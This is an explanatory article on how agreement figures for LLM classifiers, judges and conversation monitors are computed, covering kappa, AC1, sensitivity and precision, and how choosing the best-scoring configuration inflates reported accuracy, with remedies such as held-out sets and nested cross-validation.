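# Why an LLM classifier's agreement at selection can overstate its accuracy in use, and what to report instead

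## What does an agreement figure for an LLM classifier say?

An LLM classifier is a large language model that assigns a label to a text, using a prompt that explains what the label means. The text may be a single message or a whole conversation. Companies and researchers use these classifiers to find conversations in which a user shows suicidal intent, depends emotionally on a chatbot or asks for something the provider's policies forbid. A classifier that grades another model's answers is usually called an LLM judge. A monitor is a classifier that runs on live conversations. Its labels trigger an action, such as displaying a crisis line, or are used to compute a published statistic.

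People can read only a tiny part of the conversations that a large monitor covers, so its developers compare its labels with human labels on a small set of examples. They then publish the result, for instance that the monitor agreed with clinicians on 95% of conversations. This figure can be a poor measure of how well the monitor works, partly because of how developers arrive at it and partly because of what agreement measures.

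### How developers make a classifier, and where the figure arises

OpenAI's EmoClassifiersV1 is a well-documented example. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) defined twenty-five labels, among them loneliness, possible dependence on the model and the use of pet names by the assistant. For each label, they prompted a model with a question to answer yes, no or unsure. They validated each classifier on "a small set of internal conversation examples" and then ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. To protect users' privacy, no human reviewed those conversations. They present the output as descriptive statistics about usage, not as a precise account of any one conversation, and report that it correlates with users' survey answers.

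Many developers also try several models, reword the prompt, move the threshold (the score above which a conversation is flagged), or run the model several times and take a majority vote before they settle on a classifier. Each combination of model, prompt, threshold and number of runs is a candidate configuration. The developer scores every candidate against the reference labels, meaning the human labels or the consensus of several people, and deploys the one that agrees best.

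The published figure usually comes from this comparison, so it is the winner's score on the same examples used to pick the winner. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) used the same 75 tasks to choose the panel of LLM judges for *DistressBench*, a benchmark of chatbot replies to users in crisis, and to report the panel's agreement with clinicians, though they also estimated how much the choice had inflated the figure. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) makes a smaller comparison, of judges that assess replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Against the same human consensus, the judge built on Gemini reached a kappa (a measure of agreement explained below) of 0.75, the one built on Qwen 0.68 and the one built on Kimi 0.56. The paper reports all three figures, but a developer who needed only one judge would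 keep Gemini and might quote 0.75 alone.

The conclusions an agreement figure can support depend on which labelled conversations it was computed from. A selection set contains the conversations a developer uses to choose among candidate configurations. A held-out set contains conversations that played no part in any choice and that the developer scores once, after freezing the configuration. A live sample contains conversations drawn at random, or with known probabilities, from the traffic the monitor sees and then labelled by people.

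*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an audit of models that read both images and text, comes close to the held-out design. The audit fixed Claude Opus 4.7 as its main judge when it locked its procedure, before scoring the validation sample of 200 trials. Choosing among judges can't inflate agreement on a sample scored after the choice. That agreement may still be a poor guide to live performance if the sample comes from a different source than the live traffic, such as dialogues that clinicians wrote for the sample. Only a live sample gives direct evidence of accuracy in use, meaning the classifier's error rates on live conversations at the threshold and version actually running.

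### One classifier, several numbers

Suppose that a monitor for suicidal intent reads 1,000 conversations, of which 10 are true cases according to the reference labels. It flags 8 of those 10, and it also flags 20 of the 990 others. A confusion matrix crosses the classifier's labels with the reference labels:

| | True case | Non-case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 8 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false positives, FP) | 28 |
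| Classifier does not flag | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 970 (true negatives, TN) | 972 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Most of the usual metrics are simple ratios of these cells:

- Raw agreement, the share of conversations on which classifier and reference label coincide: (TP + TN) / all = 978 / 1,000 = 97.8%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, the share of true cases that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 8 / 10 = 80%.
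- Specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) = 970 / 990 = 98.0%.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value, the share of flagged conversations that are true cases: TP / (TP + FP) = 8 / 28 = 29%.
- Base rate, also called prevalence, the share of all conversations that are true cases: (TP + FN) / all = 10 / 1,000 = 1%.

The classifier agrees with the human labels on 97.8% of conversations, but 20 of the 28 conversations it flags are false positives. A classifier that never flagged anything would agree with the labels on 990 of 1,000 conversations, or 99%, but would find none of the people it was meant to find.

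Real judges can behave this way. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, used an LLM judge to check, among other things, whether model responses contained a faithful description. The judge agreed with the authors' labels on 102 of 105 responses. It had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies the authors had identified. They caught the problem because they looked at label frequencies and types of disagreement as well as total agreement.

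Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For two labels, p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of conversations each rater labels positive. This is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rate, without reading the conversations. In the example, the classifier flags 2.8% of conversations and the humans flag 1%. At those rates, random labels would both be positive on 0.03% of conversations and both negative on 96.23%, so p_e is 0.9626. Kappa is then (0.9780 − 0.9626) / (1 − 0.9626), or about 0.41.

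For the classifier that never flags, chance agreement and raw agreement are both 99%, so kappa is zero. This is the main argument for reporting kappa. The psychosis study preferred kappa to another common metric because it handles imbalanced labels well, and kappa does handle them well in this respect.

### Why kappa falls when one label dominates

If the same classifier labels a set of 100 cases and 100 non-cases with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, it flags 80 of the cases and about 2 of the non-cases. Raw agreement drops to about 89%, while kappa rises to about 0.78.

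Many papers describe agreement using a verbal scale borrowed from the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out this scale, on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". The same classifier's agreement is therefore moderate on the first set and substantial on the second. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary.

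The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged as κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e), which is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On the 1,000 conversations, the disagreement expected by chance is only 3.7% of items, because nearly all of them are non-cases. The classifier's 22 mistakes are 2.2% of items, or about 60% of the disagreement expected by chance. On the balanced set, the classifier is wrong on 11% of items, but the disagreement expected by chance is 50%, so the ratio is only about a fifth.

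Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumed that each rater is equally good at recognizing cases and non-cases, and that raters make errors independently. Under those assumptions, raw agreement does not depend on the base rate, while kappa shrinks to zero as the base rate approaches 0 or 1. His equation implies that a classifier that is right on 95% of cases and 95% of non-cases, scored against perfect reference labels, has a kappa of 0.90 when half the conversations are cases and 0.26 when 1% are.

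The effect also shows up between human experts. In DistressBench, three clinicians judged whether chatbot replies met particular criteria. Replies met the criteria on disclaimers, such as saying that the chatbot is not a clinician, only about 5% of the time. The clinicians gave the same verdict on 92.8% of these criteria, more than on any other type, yet their kappa was 0.274. The kappa alone would suggest that they could barely agree on what counts as a disclaimer.

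### What Gwet's AC1 changes

Gwet's remedy, which he named AC1, keeps the form of the kappa formula and replaces the estimate of chance agreement. He argued that chance agreement arises only where at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on an unknown part of the items, not on all of them. When someone guesses between two labels, the raters agree half the time. To estimate how often guessing happens, Gwet used the spread of the labels: an even split suggests much guessing, a lopsided one little. If p₊ is the average share of positive labels across the two raters, his chance term is

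p_e = 2p₊(1 − p₊)

AC1's chance term never exceeds one half. When one label dominates, it goes to zero, whereas kappa's chance term approaches one. For the clinicians' verdicts on disclaimers, AC1 is 0.920, close to their raw agreement, and Rein and colleagues consider AC1 the more faithful summary in this case. The audit of vision-language models also used AC1 as its main coefficient, after its experts reached 97 to 99% raw agreement on labels with base rates of 5% and 99% but still had low kappas.

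Statisticians disagree about when to use AC1 instead of kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify how 57 clinical trials assigned their participants, and nearly all the trials fell into one category. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues suggest that AC1 might always be the appropriate choice. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports the opposing view that any "chance" term follows from a model of how raters assign labels, so a researcher who swaps kappa for AC1 has adopted a different model, not repaired the old estimate. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, kappa and AC1 values are not comparable, and the Landis and Koch adjectives do not apply to AC1.

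The objection to AC1 is serious for a monitor, as Gwet's own example shows. Two raters looked for a trait in 125 people. Both found it in 118, one rater alone found it in 5, the other alone found it in 2, and they never agreed that it was absent. They agreed on 94% of people and AC1 is 0.94, yet a kappa-like coefficient is slightly negative, which Gwet treats as a paradox. But seven people received a "no" from one rater, and the other rater said "yes" for all seven. If "no" were the label that mattered, as "suicidal intent" is for a monitor, a coefficient near zero would be reasonable.

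The worked example gives the same warning:

| | Classifier, 10 cases in 1,000 | Never flags, 10 cases in 1,000 | Same classifier, 100 cases in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 97.8% | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 29% | no alarms | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0 | 0.78 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

AC1 gives a higher score to the classifier that never flags anything than to the one that finds 8 cases in 10. This is because Gwet's model assumes that raters who are not guessing are right, so a lopsided distribution of labels counts as a sign of certainty, even when it comes from a classifier that always answers no. AC1 can be a sensible check on whether human experts understand a rare label in the same way, but it is a bad basis for choosing a monitor or claiming that one works.

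Kappa avoids that problem, but it doesn't show how many alarms are false. Both coefficients combine missed cases and false alarms into one number and treat the two raters symmetrically, so they don't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Suppose a second classifier flags only 3 of the 10 true cases and 1 of the 990 others. Its kappa is 0.43, almost the same as the first classifier's 0.41. But 3 of its 4 alarms are correct, against 8 of 28 for the first, and it misses 7 people instead of 2. A hospital that must call back every flagged user would prefer the second classifier, and a company that wants to miss nobody would prefer the first, but kappa doesn't help either of them choose. The hospital and the company need the four cells of the confusion matrix, or sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, from which they can calculate precision.

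### How far raw agreement overstates LLM judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 LLM judges from nine providers on three public benchmarks. These were MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons in which human experts had preferred one of two chatbot answers or called a tie), JudgeBench (350 items with objectively correct labels) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer). Raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark. The gap ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points on MT-Bench and averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench by kappa, agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate by tens of percentage points,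 and they recommend reporting kappa or a similar coefficient as the main figure.

Chance correction alone cannot explain the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues describe the benchmark's three labels as balanced, with chance agreement of about one third, and equate raw agreement of 85% with a kappa of about 0.48. Their formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Most likely, their raw agreement leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include the ties, so the two numbers describe different sets of items. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it. RewardBench is the cleaner test. It has two evenly split labels, and the formula predicts a gap of about 9 points at the judges' average raw agreement, close to the 10 they found.

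The direction of the result therefore holds, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the mix of labels. When the positive label is rare, the gap can be wider than any Norman and colleagues measured, and in the 1,000-conversation example it is 57 points.

Their data also show that a judge can agree with itself from run to run while repeating the same mistakes. Some developers report this kind of consistency. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it also had the strongest tendency of all 21 judges to favour an answer because of its position in the pair, and its kappa against the correct labels on JudgeBench was only 0.289.

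### Why the figure may not carry over to use

Even the right metric describes performance only on the examples used to compute it, and live performance may be worse for several reasons. The configuration with the best score on a selection set has usually had some luck with those examples, so its score tends to be too high, an effect called selection optimism. The labelled examples may be clearer than ordinary conversations, or people may have labelled them in a way that raises agreement with the classifier. True cases may be much rarer in live traffic, which lowers precision even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Live conversations may also differ in length, language or subject, which changes sensitivity and specificity. Finally, the provider may alter the model, the prompt or the threshold after the test, so that the published figure describes a classifier that is no longer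 in use.

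## Why does choosing the best-scoring classifier inflate its score?

A labelled set holds only some of the conversations that a developer might have sampled, so a classifier's score on it depends partly on luck. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, split such a score into two parts. Applied to an LLM classifier, the split is:

score = true agreement + noise

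True agreement is the share of reference labels that the classifier would match over an unlimited supply of conversations of the same kind. Noise is the difference between the score on a particular sample and true agreement. A configuration that makes more errors on sarcasm will score too low on a set with a lot of it and too high on a set with very little. If a developer chooses one configuration in advance and scores it on many randomly drawn sets, the noise averages to zero, so the score is an unbiased estimate of true agreement.

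Suppose two configurations both have a true agreement of 85%, and the developer scores both and keeps the one with the higher score. The two noise terms still average zero in the long run, but the developer keeps the score with the higher noise term, which is above the average of the two unless they tie. The winner's noise is therefore positive on average, even though neither score was biased before the comparison. With more candidates, the highest score is more likely to be inflated by luck.

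Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, express this as a probability. If K candidates are equally good, and each independently is as likely to score above its true performance as below it, the chance that the best score is too high is 1 − (1/2)^K. That is 75% for two candidates and 99.9% for ten.

A developer can choose a good classifier even when its score is inflated. Piironen and Vehtari point out that a good choice only requires scores that put the candidates in roughly the right order. But the developer would still be wrong to quote the winner's score as an estimate of how well it works.

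### How large the optimism is

For K equally good candidates with true agreement a, all scored on the same n examples, selection optimism is approximately

optimism ≈ √(a(1 − a)/n) × m_K × √(1 − ρ)

The first factor is the standard error, the typical size of the noise in one candidate's score. The second, m_K, is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It converts "the best of K" into a number of standard errors:

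| Candidates (K) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m_K | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The last factor contains ρ, the correlation between the candidates' scores, and is 1 when the scores are independent.

If 20 independent candidates each have a true agreement of 85%, the standard error of each score on 50 examples is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50), or about 5 points. The winner's expected excess is 1.87 times that, or 9.4 points, so it should score about 94%. This calculation uses a normal approximation, which ignores the 100% limit on scores, but an exact binomial calculation gives almost the same answer, 93.6%. The winner makes about 3 mistakes on the selection set but would make 7 or 8 on a typical new set of 50.

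With 500 examples the standard error drops to 1.6 points and the excess to about 3. A correlation of 0.7 multiplies each figure by √0.3, or 0.55:

| Expected excess of the winner's score | 50 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent candidates | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 candidates, correlation 0.7 | 5.2 points | 1.6 points |

The inflation depends more on the number of examples than on the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 100 increases it by only about a third, but cutting the examples from 500 to 100 more than doubles it.

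The n in the formula is the number of examples used to calculate the metric, which can be far smaller than the labelled set. If a developer chooses a classifier by its sensitivity on 1,000 conversations, of which 10 are true cases, n is 10. At a true sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, trace how the excess builds up as the examples come in one by one. They define the selection premium as the expected gain from being free to switch to a new leader after one more example, compared with committing to the current leader. The premium is largest when all candidates are tied, as they are at the start, and shrinks as their totals drift apart. For equally good candidates with normally distributed noise, it falls below 10% of its initial value by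 the 26th example. The first quarter of the examples produces half of the total excess.

That total is the number of lucky correct answers. With 20 independent candidates, the winner has about 5 lucky answers after 50 examples and about 15 after 500. The number of lucky answers only triples while the number of examples grows tenfold, so the inflation of the percentage falls from 9 points to 3.

### Why candidates share their luck

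The scores of candidates tested on the same examples are rarely independent. Every reasonable configuration labels the easy conversations correctly, and most mislabel the conversations that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference label. Two prompts for the same model also share that model's weaknesses. If the set contains unusually many easy conversations, all the scores go up.

This shared luck cannot help one candidate beat another, which is why the factor √(1 − ρ) appears. Each candidate's noise has a part common to all candidates, with a share ρ of the variance, and a part of its own, with the remaining 1 − ρ. The common part averages zero and is the same whichever candidate wins, so it adds nothing to the expected excess. The candidates' own parts have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error, so the expected excess shrinks by the same factor. This form assumes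 that every pair of candidates has the same correlation. The result that de la Pena and colleagues prove for normal noise also allows unequal correlations, but then a maximum that usually has to come from simulation replaces m_K√(1 − ρ).

A developer can estimate the correlation between two candidates' mistakes from how often their labels differ. If two classifiers each have 85% agreement and make their mistakes independently on a yes-or-no task, they will differ on about 13 of 50 conversations. At a correlation of 0.7, they will differ on only about 4. Rewordings of one prompt may well differ that rarely or even less, while models from different providers should usually differ more often. Comparing 20 small rewordings therefore inflates the winning score less than comparing 20 very different systems.

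### When one candidate is clearly better

The formula assumes equally good candidates, which is the worst case. The winner's noise can't exceed the largest noise in the group, and the formula gives the expected size of that largest noise. When true agreement varies, the winner often scores highest because it is better, with less help from noise. Similarly, de la Pena and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the winning score and the best candidate's true score is largest when all candidates are equally good.

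Suppose one candidate has a true agreement of 92% and 19 others have 85%. With 500 examples, the best score among the 19 should be about 88%, so the developer will nearly always choose the stronger candidate, and its score will be close to unbiased. With 50 examples, the best score among the 19 should be about 93.5%, so the developer will often choose a weaker candidate whose score is well above its true 85%. Whether the best candidate stands out therefore depends on the noise in the scores as well as the difference in quality.

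The bias may be absent or negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, likewise call the bias negligible for two candidates. They mean that it is small compared with the standard error, but on a small set it can still be a few points. For two independent candidates, each with 85% agreement on 50 examples, the formula gives a bias of 2.8 points.

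### From gene data to "preliminary studies"

Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. In 1974, Mervyn Stone distinguished between using data to choose a model and using data to assess the chosen one. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* says that many researchers still reported the chosen model's error during selection as its performance, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the resulting bias can be.

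Varma and Simon worked on gene-expression data, where researchers often have thousands of measurements on a few dozen patients. They generated at least 1,000 artificial data sets of 40 samples, each sample with 6,000 random features and one of two class labels. No feature differed between the classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They tuned a classifier's settings by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring on the rest and rotating the parts. The lowest cross-validation error rate averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. The tuned classifiers did no better than chance on 20,000 fresh samples.

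Some researchers tuned their classifier's settings once on all the data, often by hand in a "preliminary study", and only then split the data to measure performance. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) compared this practice with tuning the settings separately within each split, on 13 benchmark data sets. The preliminary study made the error rate look lower on all 13, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, although the classifier had only two settings to tune. Splitting the data afterwards could not remove the bias, because the settings already reflected peculiarities of the examples later used for testing.

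They also found that the bias can change which method appears best. When they evaluated one classifier with a common but biased procedure and two others with an unbiased one, the first came out significantly better. When they used the unbiased procedure for all three, the classifiers were practically tied. The same can happen when a paper compares a carefully tuned LLM classifier with a baseline that got a single attempt. With 50 prompts tried on 200 examples, a true agreement of 85% and a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives the tuned classifier a spurious lead of about 3 points.

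### Choices that nobody counts

A developer who compares a written list of 20 configurations knows K, but much selection happens without such a list. Suppose a developer reads a classifier's errors on 50 examples, notices that it flagged two sets of song lyrics as suicidal intent, and adds an instruction to the prompt to ignore lyrics. If the change works, the score on those 50 examples rises by 4 points. But if such lyrics turn up in only 1 in 500 conversations of this kind, true agreement rises by at most 0.2 points. The instruction may be sensible, but the 4-point gain overstates its benefit because the developer measured it on the same examples that suggested the change.

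Choosing a threshold is also selection. A classifier that rates conversations from 0 to 100 has about a hundred possible thresholds, and the best one's agreement is probably partly luck. Neighbouring thresholds give most conversations the same label, so the candidates are highly correlated. Choosing among them therefore still inflates the score, but much less than choosing among a hundred independent classifiers would.

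The same goes for decisions about what to report. A developer who calculates raw agreement, kappa and sensitivity, and then leads with whichever looks best, is choosing partly on noise. Dropping a label because it scored badly has the same effect. Suppose a classifier assigns five labels, each with a true agreement of 85% and each tested on its own 50 examples. If the developer drops the worst-scoring label as "too ambiguous", the average score rises by about 1.5 points, though the classifier is no better at any of the other four. There can be good reasons to drop a label, such as human experts being unable to agree on it, but it's safer to decide before seeing the classifier's results.

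These choices are hard to count because abandoned prompts often leave no record, and because developers may reuse wording that a colleague already tuned on the same examples. Even a complete count can understate the problem. A developer might test a prompt on 50 examples, see the exact score, write a second prompt in response, see its score and write a third. That is only three prompts, but each of the two scores had 51 possible values, and a different score might have led to a different revision, so the third prompt could have been any of up to 51 × 51 = 2,601. The optimism can therefore exceed what the formula gives for K = 3. The figure for K = 2,601, about 3.5 standard errors, is an upper limit that real developers are unlikely to approach, since most of those prompts would be nearly identical. Developers who read the individual errors learn far more than the score tells them, which makes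 the number of possible prompts even larger.

Researchers have studied this kind of reuse as adaptive data analysis since the mid-2010s, in papers such as *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). "Adaptive" means that earlier results on the data influence which question the analyst asks next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a reusable holdout, in which analysts can use their training data freely but can consult the holdout only through an algorithm that limits what they learn from it. The guarantee depends on a short record being enough to describe the whole exchange between analyst and holdout. If the answers contain little information, they can lead the analyst to only a few different analyses.

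The simplest such answer is "pass" or "fail". If the developer in the example stops at the first pass, they reach the third prompt only after two failures, so there are again three possible prompts. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a holdout that returns only yes-or-no answers. It also states that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. A small labelled set therefore supports much less reuse than a large one.

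### Why a confidence interval does not cover the bias

Developers often publish a 95% confidence interval with the agreement figure. The interval accounts for chance variation in the score of one classifier fixed in advance, though readers may assume it also covers the luck involved in picking the best scorer. The usual calculation uses only the winner's score and the number of examples, so it gives the same interval whether the developer tried one configuration or a thousand.

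In the example with 20 independent candidates and 500 examples, a typical winner scores 88%. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 85.2% to 90.8%, which just excludes the true value of 85%. A single candidate's score is more than 1.96 standard errors too high 2.5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 is too high by that much is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. The winner's interval therefore misses the true value about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%, nearly always because it is too high.

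A larger selection set shrinks the score's inflation and the interval's width at the same rate, so the interval still misses about 40% of the time, though by less.

### Correcting the winner's score afterwards

A developer who kept every candidate's score can estimate the optimism without new labels. McLatchie and Vehtari developed a method for doing this with statistical models compared by cross-validation. It treats the candidates' differences from a simple baseline model as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, estimates the spread of that distribution from the upper half of the observed differences, and multiplies the spread by an approximation to m_K. If the best candidate beats the baseline by less than this product, the method treats the candidates as practically equivalent. For 20 candidates the approximation gives 1.96 instead of the exact 1.87, because McLatchie and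 Vehtari chose a conservative constant.

In a simulation with 100 data points and no truly useful candidate, the calculated excess closely matched the average excess over 100 repetitions. The method takes seconds or minutes, while more thorough alternatives may take many hours.

When candidate LLM classifiers are scored on the same examples, the spread of their scores already reflects their correlation, because luck that they all share moves every score equally and leaves the spread unchanged. With 20 equally good candidates, 500 examples and a correlation of 0.7, the scores should have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the best should beat the average by about 1.6 points through luck alone. A 2-point lead over the average is therefore little evidence that the winner is better.

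This shortcut has limits. McLatchie and Vehtari assume that the candidates' differences are independent and roughly normal. They offer a check for distributions with too many extreme values, but it needs at least 10 candidates. If the candidates differ in true quality, part of the spread is real and the correction may be too large. They also show that the bias can build up when each choice starts from the previous winner, as when a developer keeps improving the best prompt so far. A correction that uses only the final round of scores would miss the bias added in earlier rounds, and a developer who kept no scores can't apply the correction.

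### Scoring a frozen configuration once

The most direct remedy is to set aside a held-out set before tuning starts and to publish the frozen configuration's score on it, whatever the result. The developer makes every choice on the selection set, including the prompt, threshold, metric and list of categories. Because the held-out examples don't influence these choices, the noise they add to the score averages zero, however many candidates the developer tried. Nobody needs to know K or ρ, and the ordinary confidence interval is valid again.

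Labelled examples held out for testing can't be used to choose the classifier. To estimate an agreement of about 85% to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly 200 held-out examples. Getting to within 3 points takes about 540. For sensitivity, these counts include only true cases. A team with 500 labelled conversations might use 300 to choose a classifier and 200 to test it. The scores used to choose would be somewhat noisier than with all 500, and the published agreement would have a margin of error of 5 points.

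If a developer revises the prompt after a disappointing held-out score and tests again on the same examples, the held-out set has become part of the selection set. How much this inflates the score depends on how much the developer reuses the set. Scoring two finalists on 200 held-out examples and publishing the better result adds only about 0.8 points, assuming 85% agreement and a correlation of 0.7 between their scores. Many rounds of reading errors and rewriting the prompt can bring back most of the original inflation. Once developers have learned from a held-out set, they can move it into the selection set and label a new one.

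In June 2026, Meta described a version of this separation for a system that uses language models to classify data fields for privacy controls. Meta keeps the process that improves prompts and rules separate from the one that produces human-reviewed reference labels, and model-generated labels do not automatically become reference labels. Before a new rule takes effect, Meta tests it on held-out reviewed examples and then runs it on production-like traffic without letting it change any decisions. This is stricter than using one set both to select a classifier and to report its score. But if many candidate rules are tested on the same held-out examples, a few will pass by luck, so the later test on traffic is a useful second check.

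A held-out set removes selection optimism only. Any differences between the labelled examples and live conversations remain.

### Repeating the whole selection in nested cross-validation

Developers with few labels may not be able to spare 200 of them. Nested cross-validation lets each example serve both purposes, though never at the same time. Varma and Simon recommended it, and *Cross-validation pitfalls* identifies it with a procedure that Stone had already defined. With 500 labelled conversations and five parts, it works as follows:

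1. Divide the conversations at random into five parts of 100.
2. Set one part aside and carry out the entire selection on the other 400, as if the fifth part did not exist.
3. Score the winner on the 100 conversations set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other parts and average the five scores.
5. Carry out the selection once more on all 500 conversations, and deploy the winner.

The published figure is the average from step 4, not the winning score from step 5. "Nested" refers to the selection in step 2. In conventional machine learning, that selection needs its own cross-validation because the candidates must be trained. An LLM classifier with a fixed prompt needs no training, so the developer can just compare the candidates' scores on the 400 conversations.

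The procedure needs no extra labels, and all 500 conversations contribute to the estimate. If the candidates form a fixed list, the procedure needs no extra model runs either, because the developer can store each candidate's labels once and regroup them. An automated prompt optimizer, however, has to run six times instead of once.

The figure describes the selection procedure, not the particular configuration the developer deploys. The five rounds may produce five different winners, and the final selection may produce a sixth. The average also tends to be slightly pessimistic, because each round uses fewer examples than the final one. In Varma and Simon's simulations with a real difference between the classes, nested cross-validation gave an average error rate of 35.3% when the true rate was 32.0%.

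A more serious limitation for LLM classifiers is that every step of the selection has to be repeatable from scratch. Cawley and Talbot insist on this, and their "preliminary study" shows the effect of leaving one step outside the loop. A person who has read all 500 conversations while writing the prompt can't redo that work as if they hadn't seen the 100 set aside in each round. For prompts that people revise by hand, a held-out set that they have never seen is safer, even though it uses 200 labels.

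## How large is the inflation in practice?

Measuring selection optimism requires comparing the chosen classifier's score on the examples used to choose it with its score on fresh examples from the same source, labelled by the same people. If the fresh examples come from a different source, the gap also includes the effect of the new data. Many studies that use LLM judges publish only the first score.

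### 455 panels of judges on 75 tasks

DistressBench, the benchmark of chatbot replies to users in crisis, is an exception. Clinicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as naming a crisis line. Three LLM judges separately decide whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority verdict is used.

Rein and colleagues chose the three judges from 15 models, which can form 455 panels of three. They drew 75 of the benchmark's 718 tasks, collected replies from four chatbots, and had three licensed clinicians judge every reply against every criterion. This gave them 2,908 criterion judgments. They calculated each panel's kappa against each clinician and ranked the panels by the average of the three values. The top-ranked panel was Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

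They then cross-validated the whole selection. In one version, they held out each of the 75 tasks in turn, ranked the panels on the other 74, and applied the winner to the held-out task. In the other, they held out a fifth of the tasks at a time and repeated the procedure 20 times.

| How the panel was scored | Kappa | How often the selection picked the same panel |
|---|---|---|
| On the tasks used to choose it | 0.732 | |
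| One task left out at a time | 0.726 | 73 of 75 rounds |
| A fifth of the tasks left out at a time | 0.721 | 51% of rounds |

The optimism is therefore between 0.006 and 0.011. The higher figure may be slightly too high, because each of those selections used only 60 tasks. Rein and colleagues held out whole tasks, not single judgments. Judgments about the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so the held-out score would have been too high if some judgments about a held-out conversation had remained in the selection set.

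This comparison isolates selection optimism because the held-out tasks came from the same benchmark, with replies from the same chatbots and labels from the same clinicians. But it covers only the choice of panel, not the effect of a developer revising the judges' prompt while looking at the same tasks.

The winning panel's kappa was only 0.0011 higher than the next-best panel's, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.010. When Rein and colleagues left out the criteria about disclaimers, the winning panel fell to 14th place. They describe their panel as a choice from a large set of near-equivalent panels, not as the best one.

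### Why 455 candidates added so little

The inflation is only about 0.01, although choosing among many nearly equal candidates should produce more. The main reason is that the panels shared most of the chance error in their scores. All 455 were built from the same 15 models, and 234 of the winner's 454 competitors had at least one judge in common with it. Majority voting also removes many of the mistakes that only one judge makes.

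By the formula from the previous section, the expected inflation would have been about 0.04 if the panels' luck had been independent, even if all 2,908 judgments counted as independent examples. The interval for the winner's lead over its nearest rival gives a rough estimate of the luck that the panels did not share. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.0046 for the difference between the two kappas, or 0.0033 for each panel's unshared luck. The highest of 455 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.0 standard errors above the mean, so the expected inflation from unshared luck is about 3.0 × 0.0033, or 0.010.

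That is very close to the cross-validation result, though the match is partly coincidence. The calculation treats all panels as equally good, which makes its result too high. It also relies on two panels that both include Claude Opus 4.8 and may have shared more luck than most pairs, which would make its result too low.

The ranking also suggests that the inflation was small. The panel in 308th place had a kappa of 0.718, so about two thirds of the panels were within 0.014 of the winner. That range includes differences in both luck and quality.

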